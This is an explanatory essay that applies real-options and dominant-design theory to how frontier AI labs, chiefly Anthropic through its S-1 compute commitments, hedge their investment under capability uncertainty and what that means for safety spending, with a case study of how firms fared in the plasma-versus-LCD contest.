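# How AI Labs Hedge Under Capability Uncertainty, and What That Does to Safety Investment

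## What labs are unsure of, and the ideas of real options and dominant designs

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They commit very large sums to chips, data centres and staff before they know which abilities their models will gain, or which of those abilities will matter. A lab can hedge, or limit its loss if its main bet proves wrong, by spreading money over several lines of research or holding some back until it knows more. Either choice may affect its safety work, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Safety spending might rise or fall, or the total might stay the same while researchers turn to different dangers. Economists and management scholars have long studied how firms invest under uncertainty, and much of the vocabulary for describing these choices comes from two of their ideas, the real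 option and the dominant design.

### Four kinds of capability uncertainty

Labs are unsure which abilities will arrive at all. At the end of 2026, for example, nobody knows whether a model will soon be able to run an AI research programme without people, from the choice of question to the finished result.

Labs are also unsure about timing. A lab can be right that an ability is coming and still misjudge the year badly enough to wreck its plans. Computing capacity is the clearest case, since labs contract for it well ahead. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview about the company's IPO, an analyst wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 it had already contracted, how much was under construction, and what late delivery would do to its finances. A lab that orders too little has to limit usage, put off new customers or buy more expensive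 capacity elsewhere, while one that orders for abilities that arrive two years late pays for chips it cannot fully use.

Labs are also unsure about design, the main technical recipe for building a system. The prevailing recipe is a large language model trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The industry may rely on this recipe for another decade, or it may switch to systems that keep learning after release or systems that learn from video how the physical world behaves.

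Finally, a lab does not know what will sell. A model that proves hard theorems can bring prestige but little revenue, while a less prestigious model that handles invoices can earn much more. Labs do not yet know, for example, whether businesses will pay enough for teams of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) to cover the cost of the computing the agents use.

These unknowns call for different hedges. A lab that is unsure about design has reason to research more than one, while a lab that is unsure about timing has reason to sign contracts it can enlarge or shrink. A lab may hedge heavily against one unknown and hardly at all against another.

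### The option to wait

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make, expand, delay or drop a real investment later, after learning more. The name is an analogy with a financial call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, applied the idea to whole companies, arguing that part of a company's market value comes from assets it already has and part from investments it can later make or decline. In the version published in 1977, Myers called these opportunities "real options".

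Suppose a project costs 100 and will return either 180 or 60, with equal chance. A lab that invests now pays 100 for an average return of 120, a gain of 20. If the lab can instead wait a year and learn which return to expect, it will invest only if the return is 180. It then gains 80 half the time and nothing the other half, which is 40 on average. The difference of 20 is the option value of waiting. The table leaves out interest and adds two variations.

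| Choice | Gain if the return is 180 | Gain if the return is 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 80 | −40 | 20 |
| Wait a year, invest only on good news | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Invest now, with the right to resell for 80 on bad news | 80 | −20 | 30 |
| Wait a year, then invest whatever the news | 80 | −40 | 20 |

All the extra value comes from the loss the lab avoids. If the possible returns were 200 and 40, the average would still be 120, but the option value would rise to 30. With returns of 140 and 100, it would fall to zero, because the project would no longer lose money in the bad case and so no news could change the decision.

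Waiting has this value only if the cost is at least partly irreversible, new information arrives while the firm waits, and no rival takes the opportunity first. McDonald and Siegel (1982) point out in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that waiting would be worth nothing to a firm that could always recover its outlay. Most spending is only partly recoverable. A lab can resell its computers, though for well below the purchase price even when they are new, but it cannot resell the electricity and staff time that went into a failed training run.

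Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a fuller example with interest at 10 percent. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chance. Investing now is worth $300, while waiting a year to decide is worth $386, so the flexibility is worth $86. The rule business schools usually teach, to invest whenever the expected value exceeds the cost, would wrongly lead the firm to build now. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the year's lost revenue would outweigh the benefit of waiting.

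Pindyck then explains that the firm could not solve its problem by selling widgets in advance at $100 on a futures market. The contract would remove the risk but leave the value of investing now at $300, which is still less than the value of waiting. A financial hedge reduces the risk from a decision the firm has already made, while a real option lets the firm change its decision after it learns more. Most of what labs call hedging involves real options.

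In practice news comes in a trickle, and McDonald and Siegel's model allows for this. Let F be the fixed cost of a project and V the present value of its benefits, which drifts at an average rate α a year and fluctuates around that drift with volatility σ. Let ρ be the discount rate. The firm should invest when V first reaches

V* = F × β / (β − 1),

where β is the solution greater than 1 of ½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ. Take a discount rate of 2 percent, no drift, and σ² of 0.02, which is a volatility of about 14 percent a year. Then β is 2, and the firm should hold off until the benefits are twice the cost. Even if the project would only break even today, the right to undertake it is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost. More volatility means a smaller β and a higher threshold. The published article, McDonald and Siegel (1986), reports that waiting for a ratio of two to one can be right "for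 reasonable parameter values". Dixit and Pindyck's book of 1994, *Investment under Uncertainty*, brought such models together, and Sundaresan and Wang (2007) describe it as a standard textbook treatment.

The reasoning applies to harm as well as money. McDonald and Siegel open with the example of a proposed canal through the Florida Everglades. A government that waits can still build the canal later, but it cannot restore the ecology after building it. The benefits should therefore exceed the costs by some margin before construction begins.

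### The option bought with an early stake

The value of AI abilities surely fluctuates by more than 14 percent a year, so by the formula alone, labs should delay investing. They are investing anyway, partly because they face rivals and partly because much of their spending buys options rather than exercising them.

Rita McGrath, a management scholar at Columbia, extended the theory to early positions in new technologies in *A real options logic for initiating technology positioning investments* (1997). A small stake in a technology, such as a research team or a patent, lets a firm invest heavily later without obliging it to. In the example above, suppose that a lab can enter the market next year only if it has a research team in place this year, and that the team costs 5. The lab pays 5, waits for the news, and invests 100 only if the news is good. That plan is worth 35 on average, compared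 with 20 for investing everything now and 0 for staying out. Since each stake is small, a firm can hold several at once and let most lapse.

McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, looked for this behaviour in the patents of American drug companies from 1979 to 1995. They treated a company's first move into a new technical field as buying an option. Among other things, they expected a company that already held many such options to be slower to open another, since it would need to develop or drop the ones it had. They found that the companies' research investments were consistent with options reasoning, but this doesn't show that managers reasoned this way, because a shortage of money could also make a company with many projects slow to start new ones.

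A firm that holds an option to wait spends less now, while a firm that buys early stakes as options spends more. Uncertainty alone therefore does not determine whether a lab will raise or cut a given budget, including its safety budget. A lab could put off work on a danger until it knows the danger is real, or it could fund small teams on several dangers so that it can expand one of them quickly.

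Either way, the benefit depends on the firm's willingness to stop. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) contrasts "wait and see" with "act and see". The holder of a share option can wait and see, because the market publishes the share's price and nothing the holder does affects it. A firm developing a technology has to act and see, because it learns mainly from its own efforts. Such a firm can never quite prove that a project has failed, because a team that misses a milestone can say that more time, more money or a different market would have rescued the work, and its managers have reasons to say so. Adner and Levinthal conclude that options reasoning fits only where a firm fixes in advance what a project is for and when it will close. The last row of the table shows that a lab gains nothing by waiting for news if it then invests regardless.

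McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that Adner and Levinthal's test is too narrow. They argue that a project has option value whenever it gives the firm future choices and some privileged access to the results. Closure criteria written at the start also reflect what the firm knew then, and a firm that applies them rigidly may throw away unexpected discoveries. Adner and Levinthal concede that rigid rules have this drawback. Still, a hedge is meant to limit losses, and their test is more useful for that purpose. A firm that runs five parallel projects and will never close any of them has increased its spending without limiting its losses. AI development is a strong case of "act and see", since a lab learns what a design can do mainly by training larger models with it.

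### Dominant designs

Uncertainty about the design of a new product often ends when most of the industry settles on one design, after some years of trying rival ones. William Abernathy of Harvard and James Utterback of MIT described this pattern in 1978, building on work on the car industry. As Murmann and Frenken explain the theory in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (2006), a dominant design combines innovations that earlier products had introduced separately. It satisfies a broad class of buyers, wins a large share of the market, and forces competitors to imitate it or leave.

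Anderson and Tushman (1990) proposed a measurable test for a dominant design. A single configuration, or a narrow range of them, had to take more than half of new sales or installations and keep that share for at least four years. They applied the test to cement from 1888, glass from 1893 and minicomputers from 1958. Where patents were not a significant factor, one standard generally emerged after each technical breakthrough. The first version of the new technology never became the standard, and the design that did lagged behind the best technology of its day. Because the test requires four years of data, it can identify a dominant design only in retrospect.

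Christensen, Suarez and Utterback (1996), in *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries*, defined the dominant design by a product's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, rather than by market share. They studied hard disk drives, using records of nearly every maker in the world. Four features became standard: a sealed housing, a flat motor under the spindle, a particular motor for moving the heads, and control electronics inside the drive. By 1990, 98 percent of drives had all four. Only the housing and the built-in electronics, which changed how the parts worked together, helped predict which firms survived. In the version published in 1998 under the same title, they called this definition much more rigorous than earlier ones. It is stricter because a component no longer counts just because many firms use it.

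Whether AI has a dominant design depends on which of these definitions one uses and on the level of detail. Murmann and Frenken note that the petrol engine beat steam and electricity in cars by 1902, while the V-8, one form of that engine, became dominant only in the 1930s. In AI, the broad recipe is a language model trained further by reinforcement learning. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was already trained this way, using human ratings. Counted from that release, the recipe has only just completed four years. The heavier use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reached the market with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, so it could not pass a four-year test before late 2028.

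Scholars also disagree about why one design wins. Murmann and Frenken list several explanations. The design may be the best technical compromise, it may benefit from an early lead in scale, or buyers may want whatever other buyers have. Firms may also deliberately make their own design win, as JVC did when it licensed its VHS video format widely and beat Sony's Betamax. If that last explanation is right, a large firm can reduce its uncertainty about design by helping to decide the winner, so it has less reason to hedge.

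Once a dominant design emerges, firms usually change how they compete. Abernathy and Utterback expected effort to move from new products to cheaper and better ways of making the same one. Disk drives partly fit this pattern. More than 50 firms made them in 1983, when the first model with all four features appeared, and about half as many did in 1989. The time needed to design a new model fell from about 30 months to 12, and the average cost of a megabyte of storage fell from about $22 in 1984 to $3.30 in 1990. The gap between the largest and fifth-largest producers in the cost of making a comparable drive fell from as much as 40 percent in 1984 to under 5 percent in 1990. Firms that ignored the winning architecture failed more often. Yet radical innovation in the components did not slow after the architecture settled. A dominant design also doesn't always last. One study in Murmann and Frenken's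 survey found a dominant design in aircraft only from 1933 to 1942, after which variety grew again.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and release time that a lab spends on making its systems less likely to cause serious harm. It has five parts. Research looks for ways to make models pursue the goals that people intend, and to understand what is going on inside them. Testing checks, for instance, whether a particular model could help someone build a biological weapon or would deceive its supervisors. Safeguards on products include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, and limits on what an agent may do without permission. Security keeps outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers could use to run the model. It also keeps a model under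 test from reaching systems it should not touch. The fifth part is delaying the release of a finished model until the other work is done.

The line between safety work and other work is blurred. Reinforcement learning from human ratings began largely as safety research and became a main reason why chatbots were pleasant enough to sell. This is called spillover, when safety work also makes models more able or more marketable. Security protects trade secrets as well as the public. A lab may say that it delayed a model for safety when it was also short of chips. Any total for safety spending therefore depends on how much of this shared work the person counting includes.

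Delay is the hardest part to count because its cost is lost income. If a lab expects a new model to add $10 million a day in sales but holds it back for thirty days to finish testing, it gives up $300 million in expected sales. Its accounts will show only what it spent on testers' wages and computing.

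## What labs have committed to and what they have kept open

Computing power is labs' largest purchase, and they order most of it before they know what they will use it for. Their contracts for it are therefore a good place to check whether they hedge at all. Few of these contracts are public. The fullest account of them is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and filed the third revision, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November.

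### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Early reports on Anthropic's S-1 put its compute commitments at between $417 billion and about $800 billion, mostly because they counted different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $125 billion to $150 billion to that figure for capacity due between 2028 and 2031. An investor quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gave a figure of $637 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) both gave totals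 of roughly $800 billion.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) separates Anthropic's commitments by type. At the end of June, Anthropic had committed to about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases and signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. After June, it took on about $245 billion of further minimum payments. It left the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for later capacity on Google's own AI chips (TPUs) out of its table of commitments. These amounts overlap, so adding them overstates the total, and in October Anthropic left its own total blank. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but that looks like a mistake, since minimum purchases and unstarted leases together came to only about $105 billion then.

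On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed a figure it had previously left blank. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

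Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion. Four quarters at that rate would not quite cover the coming year's commitments. But revenue had grown 47 percent in a single quarter, and the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

### What Anthropic could get out of

A contract is a real option if the buyer can cancel it cheaply, and a commitment if the buyer must honour it whatever happens. Zinner (2026) sets out the terms of four large supply agreements in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. For Google, the table uses the later figure, from the November amendment.

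| Supplier | Amount | Runs to | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft does the same, though Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
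| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments totalling $276.2 billion "regardless of actual usage". Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. If a data centre opens a year late, Anthropic pays later too, which protects it against a supplier's delay but not against a fall in its own sales.

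Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, come closest to a textbook option. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, and it can cancel after a few months. But SpaceX can cancel too, and might do so if xAI needs the chips or another customer offers more. By then, replacements would probably be scarce and expensive.

A good deal of other spending may never happen. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, report that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 percent, covers arrangements that someone has the right to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Many of the conditions concern the supplier. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. Anthropic would not have to pay that amount, but it would also lose the computers.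 Such clauses make the total uncertain, but they do not let the lab decide whether or when to withdraw.

On these figures, Anthropic could escape roughly $334 billion at most, or 37 percent of the total, leaving some $561 billion. This assumes that none of the SpaceX money is in the $213.8 billion, that Anthropic cancels all the SpaceX agreements tomorrow, and that every conditional deal falls through. The amount it can drop at will is lower, because neither side can give notice on the SpaceX agreements for months.

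Outsiders cannot check the exceptions and adjustments in detail. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic had not filed the contracts, so readers had only the company's summary.

### What it pays to stay flexible

Anthropic has also kept some choices open by committing in stages. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and houses them in data centres that other companies build and run for it. It secures the building and power early and delays the larger spending on chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". This early spending buys an option, much like the research team that costs 5 in the earlier example, because a lab can choose whichever chips are best when the building is ready.

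The early payment is still substantial, though. Some of the power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, and Anthropic must pay charges under them whether or not it uses the capacity, as well as uncapped fuel costs. The chip leases arranged through Broadcom, a chip designer, last five years. If Anthropic decides in 2032 that it needs half as many chips, it can let a lease lapse, but it will still be paying for the power station. The staging therefore protects Anthropic well if it chooses the wrong chip, but does little to help if it builds too much.

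Short-term contracts are another way to stay flexible. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than the same computing on multi-year terms. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that it spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Its operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, which Anthropic attributes mainly to the short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Anthropic does not disclose how much more it paid for short-term capacity, but a 25% premium would have added $1 billion to its costs that quarter.

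According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans its computing orders around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. He explained that a lab that orders too little loses customers to its competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay the bill. A company that plans this way should run short of computing about nine times in ten. The third quarter fits that pattern, as does Anthropic's admission in the filing that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Such a company hedges by committing to few orders in advance and paying extra when demand turns out higher.

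Yet the low orders are now enormous. Anthropic's commitments rose from about $105 billion to about $900 billion in less than eleven months. The published figures are consistent with two explanations. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario may have improved that much, which its roughly fourteenfold growth in first-half revenue could justify, or the company may have become less cautious than Amodei described.

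### Several chips, several clouds, and the chance to resell

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini describes the software that makes this possible as a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns each job to a suitable chip at one of several cloud providers. Anthropic says the software took years of heavy investment. It lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. This matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic and might serve their own products first in a shortage.

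Anthropic uses four chips, but its commitments are spread unevenly across suppliers. Parekh puts the five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom at about $161 billion, the largest item in his breakdown. Together with the later TPU capacity that Anthropic leaves out of its table and the minimum it owes to Google's cloud business, these leases make much of Anthropic's future dependent on the technology of one rival, Google.

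Other labs disclose much less about their contracts, but estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allow some comparison. Like Anthropic, OpenAI rents most of its compute and has spread it across several cloud suppliers, adding Google in 2025 and Amazon in early 2026. It tripled its data-centre capacity to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

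Google and Meta mostly own their machines and have other uses for them. Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing, and about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Meta owns about a tenth, and in mid-2025 it used perhaps half of its AI computing to choose which posts and advertisements people see. If frontier models disappoint, either company can use many of its chips for other work, so the same data centre is a less risky purchase for Google than for Anthropic.

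Google has also hedged over which lab will win. It trains its own models at Google DeepMind and sells computing power to Anthropic. It bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if certain conditions are met. Google therefore stands to gain from Anthropic's success even if customers stop using its own products. But both labs rely on much the same approach, and if that approach fails, Google could lose on both.

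xAI supplies the clearest case of a lab changing its mind about computing it already had. In May 2026 it agreed to rent to Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, along with part of its successor. Epoch AI put the rent at up to $15 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI had spent on computing in the whole of 2025. By the third quarter one unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. In the earlier example, the right to resell at 80 halved the loss on bad news. xAI seems to have done better than that, since it resold into a shortage, when the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent.

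### Bets on other designs

Having a choice of suppliers does not help a lab if its basic recipe stops producing better models. The lab would need to work on other designs, and there is little evidence of how much labs spend on them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether the research improved the existing recipe or explored a different one.

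The systems that labs show in public give a rough idea of which alternatives they have kept open. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that refines a whole block of text at once instead of writing it piece by piece, and Genie 3, which generates a simulated environment that a user can move around in. Genie 3 is a world model, a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on video. Such work resembles McGrath's small early stakes, since a research team and a prototype cost very little next to a data centre. It can also support the main recipe, because a lab can use simulated worlds to train agents that still have a language model at their core.

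Some researchers who wanted to put more resources into another design have started their own companies. Yann LeCun, who has long disputed that language models can reach human-level intelligence, left Meta after leading its AI research and founded a company to build world models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded World Labs in 2024 to build models of three-dimensional space. Such companies diversify the industry, but an established lab benefits only if it can buy or copy the winning design in time.

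Anthropic's stated plan, by contrast, leans toward committing to the present approach. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A defender could call this a hedge, since a model able to run research might discover the design that replaces it, but Anthropic would first have to build that model with its present approach.

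### The case that it is one large bet

Under Adner and Levinthal's test, an investment is a real option only if the firm can abandon it and will. A sceptic could doubt that Anthropic can, because its contracts leave it owing at least $561 billion even on generous assumptions. By contrast, about 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales that it had not yet earned, a small fraction of what it has promised its suppliers.

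The financing also rewards expansion. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Part of Google's promised money depends on revenue targets. A lab that slowed down in response to bad news could lose these funds just as its bills came due, so its managers have a strong reason to interpret the news favourably.

Adner and Levinthal also wanted firms to decide in advance what conditions would lead them to close a project. The contracts state, for instance, when Anthropic may leave SpaceX, but not what evidence should lead it to do so. By this standard, a large stock of computing, several suppliers and a few research teams are all parts of a single bet that bigger models will keep producing abilities people pay for, rather than a hedge.

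The sceptic has a strong case on the sums but can infer too much from them about intentions. A firm that has never had too much computing capacity has had no reason to give any up. The SpaceX agreements will provide a partial test in 2027. If demand weakens and Anthropic promptly gives notice, it will have used the option as the theory describes. If it drops SpaceX only because cheaper capacity has become available, as Cape Fear Advisors expect, that will be ordinary cost-cutting and no evidence that it would ever retreat from its main bet.

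Some of the loss would also fall on others. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, because it leases most of what it uses. The news site Forkast describes $71 billion of debt held by separate companies that buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing part of the chips' future value on about $30 billion of it. If the chips are worth little when a lease ends, their owners and Broadcom bear the loss. This is closer to a financial hedge than to a real option, because it moves risk to others but leaves Anthropic owing the rent, with no more freedom to change course.

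### The reply that compute is itself the hedge

Labs can reply that computing power is a general-purpose resource, not a bet on any particular ability or product. A lab can move the same chips between training and serving customers, between one model and the next, and between an old design and a new one, so it can commit to the chips and decide later how to use them. Anthropic's orchestration software extends this flexibility across chips and clouds. The same flexibility would let a lab shift computing power towards safety work or away from it.

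Suppose a lab must spend 100 on computing now. Three outcomes are equally likely: design A wins, design B wins, or demand for AI slumps. Computing used for the winning design returns 180, and in every other case it returns 60.

| Kind of computing | Gain if A wins | Gain if B wins | Gain in a slump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable only for A | 80 | −40 | −40 | 0 |
| Usable for A or B | 80 | 80 | −40 | 40 |
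| Usable for A or B, with a right to cancel half | 80 | 80 | −20 | 47 |

Being able to switch designs turns a worthless project into a good one, but the lab still loses 40 in a slump, and only the right to cancel reduces that loss. Movable computing therefore hedges against uncertainty about design and some uncertainty about which products will sell. It doesn't protect the lab if customers want much less AI than the lab expected, or want it three years later.

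World models, diffusion models and most proposals for continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release, still run neural networks on the same sorts of chips, so a lab could probably switch to any of them without replacing its machines. A design that needed only a tenth as much computing would also run well on Anthropic's chips, but it would run just as well on everyone else's, and the price of computing could collapse unless cheaper AI brought in enough new customers.

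Resale has a similar weakness. xAI found a tenant because a rival badly needed capacity, but in a slump every lab with spare machines would be looking for tenants at once. The right to resell would therefore be worth least when a lab most needed it, unless the lab was part of a company with a large business outside frontier AI, such as Google or Meta.

### What the GATE model predicts

Under standard theory, we would expect labs to be more cautious than this. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) applies that idea to AI in a model of the whole economy. In the model, investment buys computing and research, which allow AI to perform a growing share of tasks. Automation then raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who wants people to consume as much as possible over time, chooses how much to invest. In the basic version, the planner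 has perfect foresight. In an optional extension, the planner is unsure how much computing it takes to automate a given share of work, but learns from results along the way. Epoch AI expected this uncertainty to reduce investment and so slow automation.

Investment has looked strong. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, nearly 1 percent of world economic output. The big cloud companies had been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years.

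These figures do not refute the model. In GATE, an uncertain planner invests less than one who knows the future, and nobody can observe what a lab with perfect foresight would have spent in 2026. Spending $1 trillion was reckless if the returns are going to disappoint, but cautious if AI is about to automate most work, in which case that lab might have spent several trillion.

The model also leaves out two things that push real labs to spend more. It has no competing firms, so its planner can wait without losing customers to a rival, the danger Amodei gave as his reason not to order too little. The planner also bears all the losses from its mistakes, whereas a lab that cannot pay its bills passes part of the loss to its landlords, lenders and chip suppliers.

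## How firms hedged in earlier industries before one design won

Makers of flat screens, personal computers and solar panels also had to spend heavily while designs were still competing. Scholars have since studied how firms fared when they picked the winner, picked the loser, backed both or waited. Backing both helped less than options theory might suggest, while some firms that bet on the loser and then switched did surprisingly well.

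### Flat screens, and firms that started with the wrong one

Older televisions and monitors used cathode-ray tubes, which got deeper as the screen got wider. From the 1960s, firms worked on two main flat replacements. Plasma displays light up tiny cells of gas, while liquid crystal displays (LCDs) use a layer of liquid crystal to block light or let it through. LCD won, but few firms could have been sure of that early on. Lehmberg, Dhanaraj and White (2019) point out in *Market adjacency and competing technologies* that LCD had no convincing lead at first in performance or cost.

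A firm in this position could back plasma, back LCD, back both, or wait for a winner. Eggers (2014), in *Competing technologies and industry evolution*, compared the results of these choices using industry data from 1965 to 2005. *Get Ahead by Betting Wrong*, a shorter account for managers, lists the sources as company data on 55 firms, details of 694 products, thousands of patents and papers, and interviews with more than 25 industry veterans. Eggers judged firms by the value of the LCD products they eventually sold. Firms that had first invested heavily in plasma did better in LCD than both firms that had backed LCD from the start and firms that began work on LCD only after it had won.

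Eggers offers two reasons. Early LCD backers spent money on early LCD designs that did not become dominant, and they were reluctant to abandon that investment when better versions arrived. Plasma firms came to LCD later and had less invested in those early designs. They had also learned something that firms backing neither technology had not, most likely what buyers wanted from a flat screen, and this knowledge was just as useful for selling LCDs.

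In the working-paper version, Eggers (2010) estimated that the advantage from early learning was a third to a half as large as the advantage from late commitment. For example, if committing late is worth 10, learning early is worth 4, and the two add up, then a firm that waits gets 10, an early LCD backer gets 4, and a plasma firm that switches to LCD gets 14. Most of the switcher's gain comes from avoiding the first generations of LCD, which it did by accident.

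IBM, the best-known case, led the market in plasma displays, then moved to LCD in the 1980s and became a leader there too. *Reversing course* (Eggers, 2015) uses interviews and internal documents to explain how. IBM's research organisation combined central and decentralised research, and its middle managers persuaded senior managers to think about the business rather than particular technical questions. Focusing on the business may help with the problem Adner and Levinthal raised, that a team can always argue that a failing project needs more time, because engineers can argue for years about whether plasma might still improve but will find it harder to deny that customers are buying something else.

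The finding covers only firms that went on to sell LCDs. It excludes any plasma firm that gave up on displays altogether, because such a firm had no LCD products to compare. Eggers calls the result an "existence proof" that a firm can choose wrongly and still succeed.

His earlier study, *Falling Flat* (Eggers, 2012), covers the same industry from 1964 to 2003 and is much less encouraging about wrong bets. Firms that had started with plasma were slower to build up new knowledge of LCD, which Eggers attributes to a bad experience that made them choose safer projects afterwards. The two results are compatible, since a firm can learn less about a technology and still make better products from what it knows. Together they suggest that firms learn about their market from a failed bet but take fewer risks in later research.

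### Why backing both did not fully protect a firm

*Falling Flat* finds that firms that backed both plasma and LCD were also slow to build knowledge of LCD, although options theory would seem to recommend holding both technologies until one wins. Eggers blames weaker incentives and the difficulty of coordinating two rival programmes. Waiting did not fully protect firms either, because latecomers had missed years of learning. Firms with related businesses, such as component supply or products that needed screens, had more reason to adapt. These assets reduced but did not remove the handicap of having backed plasma or both technologies.

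In *Keeping Options Alive*, Kim, Kim and Chen (2020) thought the answer might depend on when a firm entered the industry. They examined 330,774 display patents granted to 1,166 firms from 1970 to 2010. They counted a firm as backing one technology if more than 80 percent of its display patents in its first five years were for that technology, and as backing both otherwise. They classed firms as early entrants if they arrived before 1983, the year Seiko Epson produced the first full-colour LCD prototype. They then estimated how many patents of each kind a firm applied for each year, controlling for its size, earlier patents and partnerships, among other things.

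Among early entrants, firms that backed both LCD and plasma did worse in both technologies than firms that started with LCD. But late entrants that backed both obtained as many LCD patents as LCD specialists and about 36 percent more plasma patents. They also obtained as many plasma patents as plasma specialists and about 72 percent more LCD patents.

These percentages represent small absolute gains. On average, a firm that hedged earned 0.08 more plasma patents a year than an LCD specialist, or about one extra every twelve years, and 0.61 more LCD patents a year than a plasma specialist. Kim and colleagues reply that small annual gains add up in a slow-moving industry, and that firms had no patents in more than half of the yearly records. But the larger gain was over the small minority of firms that bet on plasma alone. Compared with the 83 percent of late entrants that chose LCD, a firm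 that hedged gained only a little more plasma knowledge.

That knowledge was useful for a while. Plasma came back in the mid-1990s because LCD makers could not yet produce very large screens, and it won more than 70 percent of the market for flat televisions larger than 40 inches. LCD later took that market as well. A firm that had kept working on plasma could profit from the revival if it noticed when the revival was ending.

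The timing of the hedge mattered even among late entrants. Firms that entered between 1983 and 1990, when plasma looked like a niche product, gained most from backing both technologies. Among firms that entered after 1990, those that backed both obtained fewer plasma patents than plasma specialists did. By then plasma's revival was under way, and a firm that wanted to sell plasma screens could commit to plasma alone.

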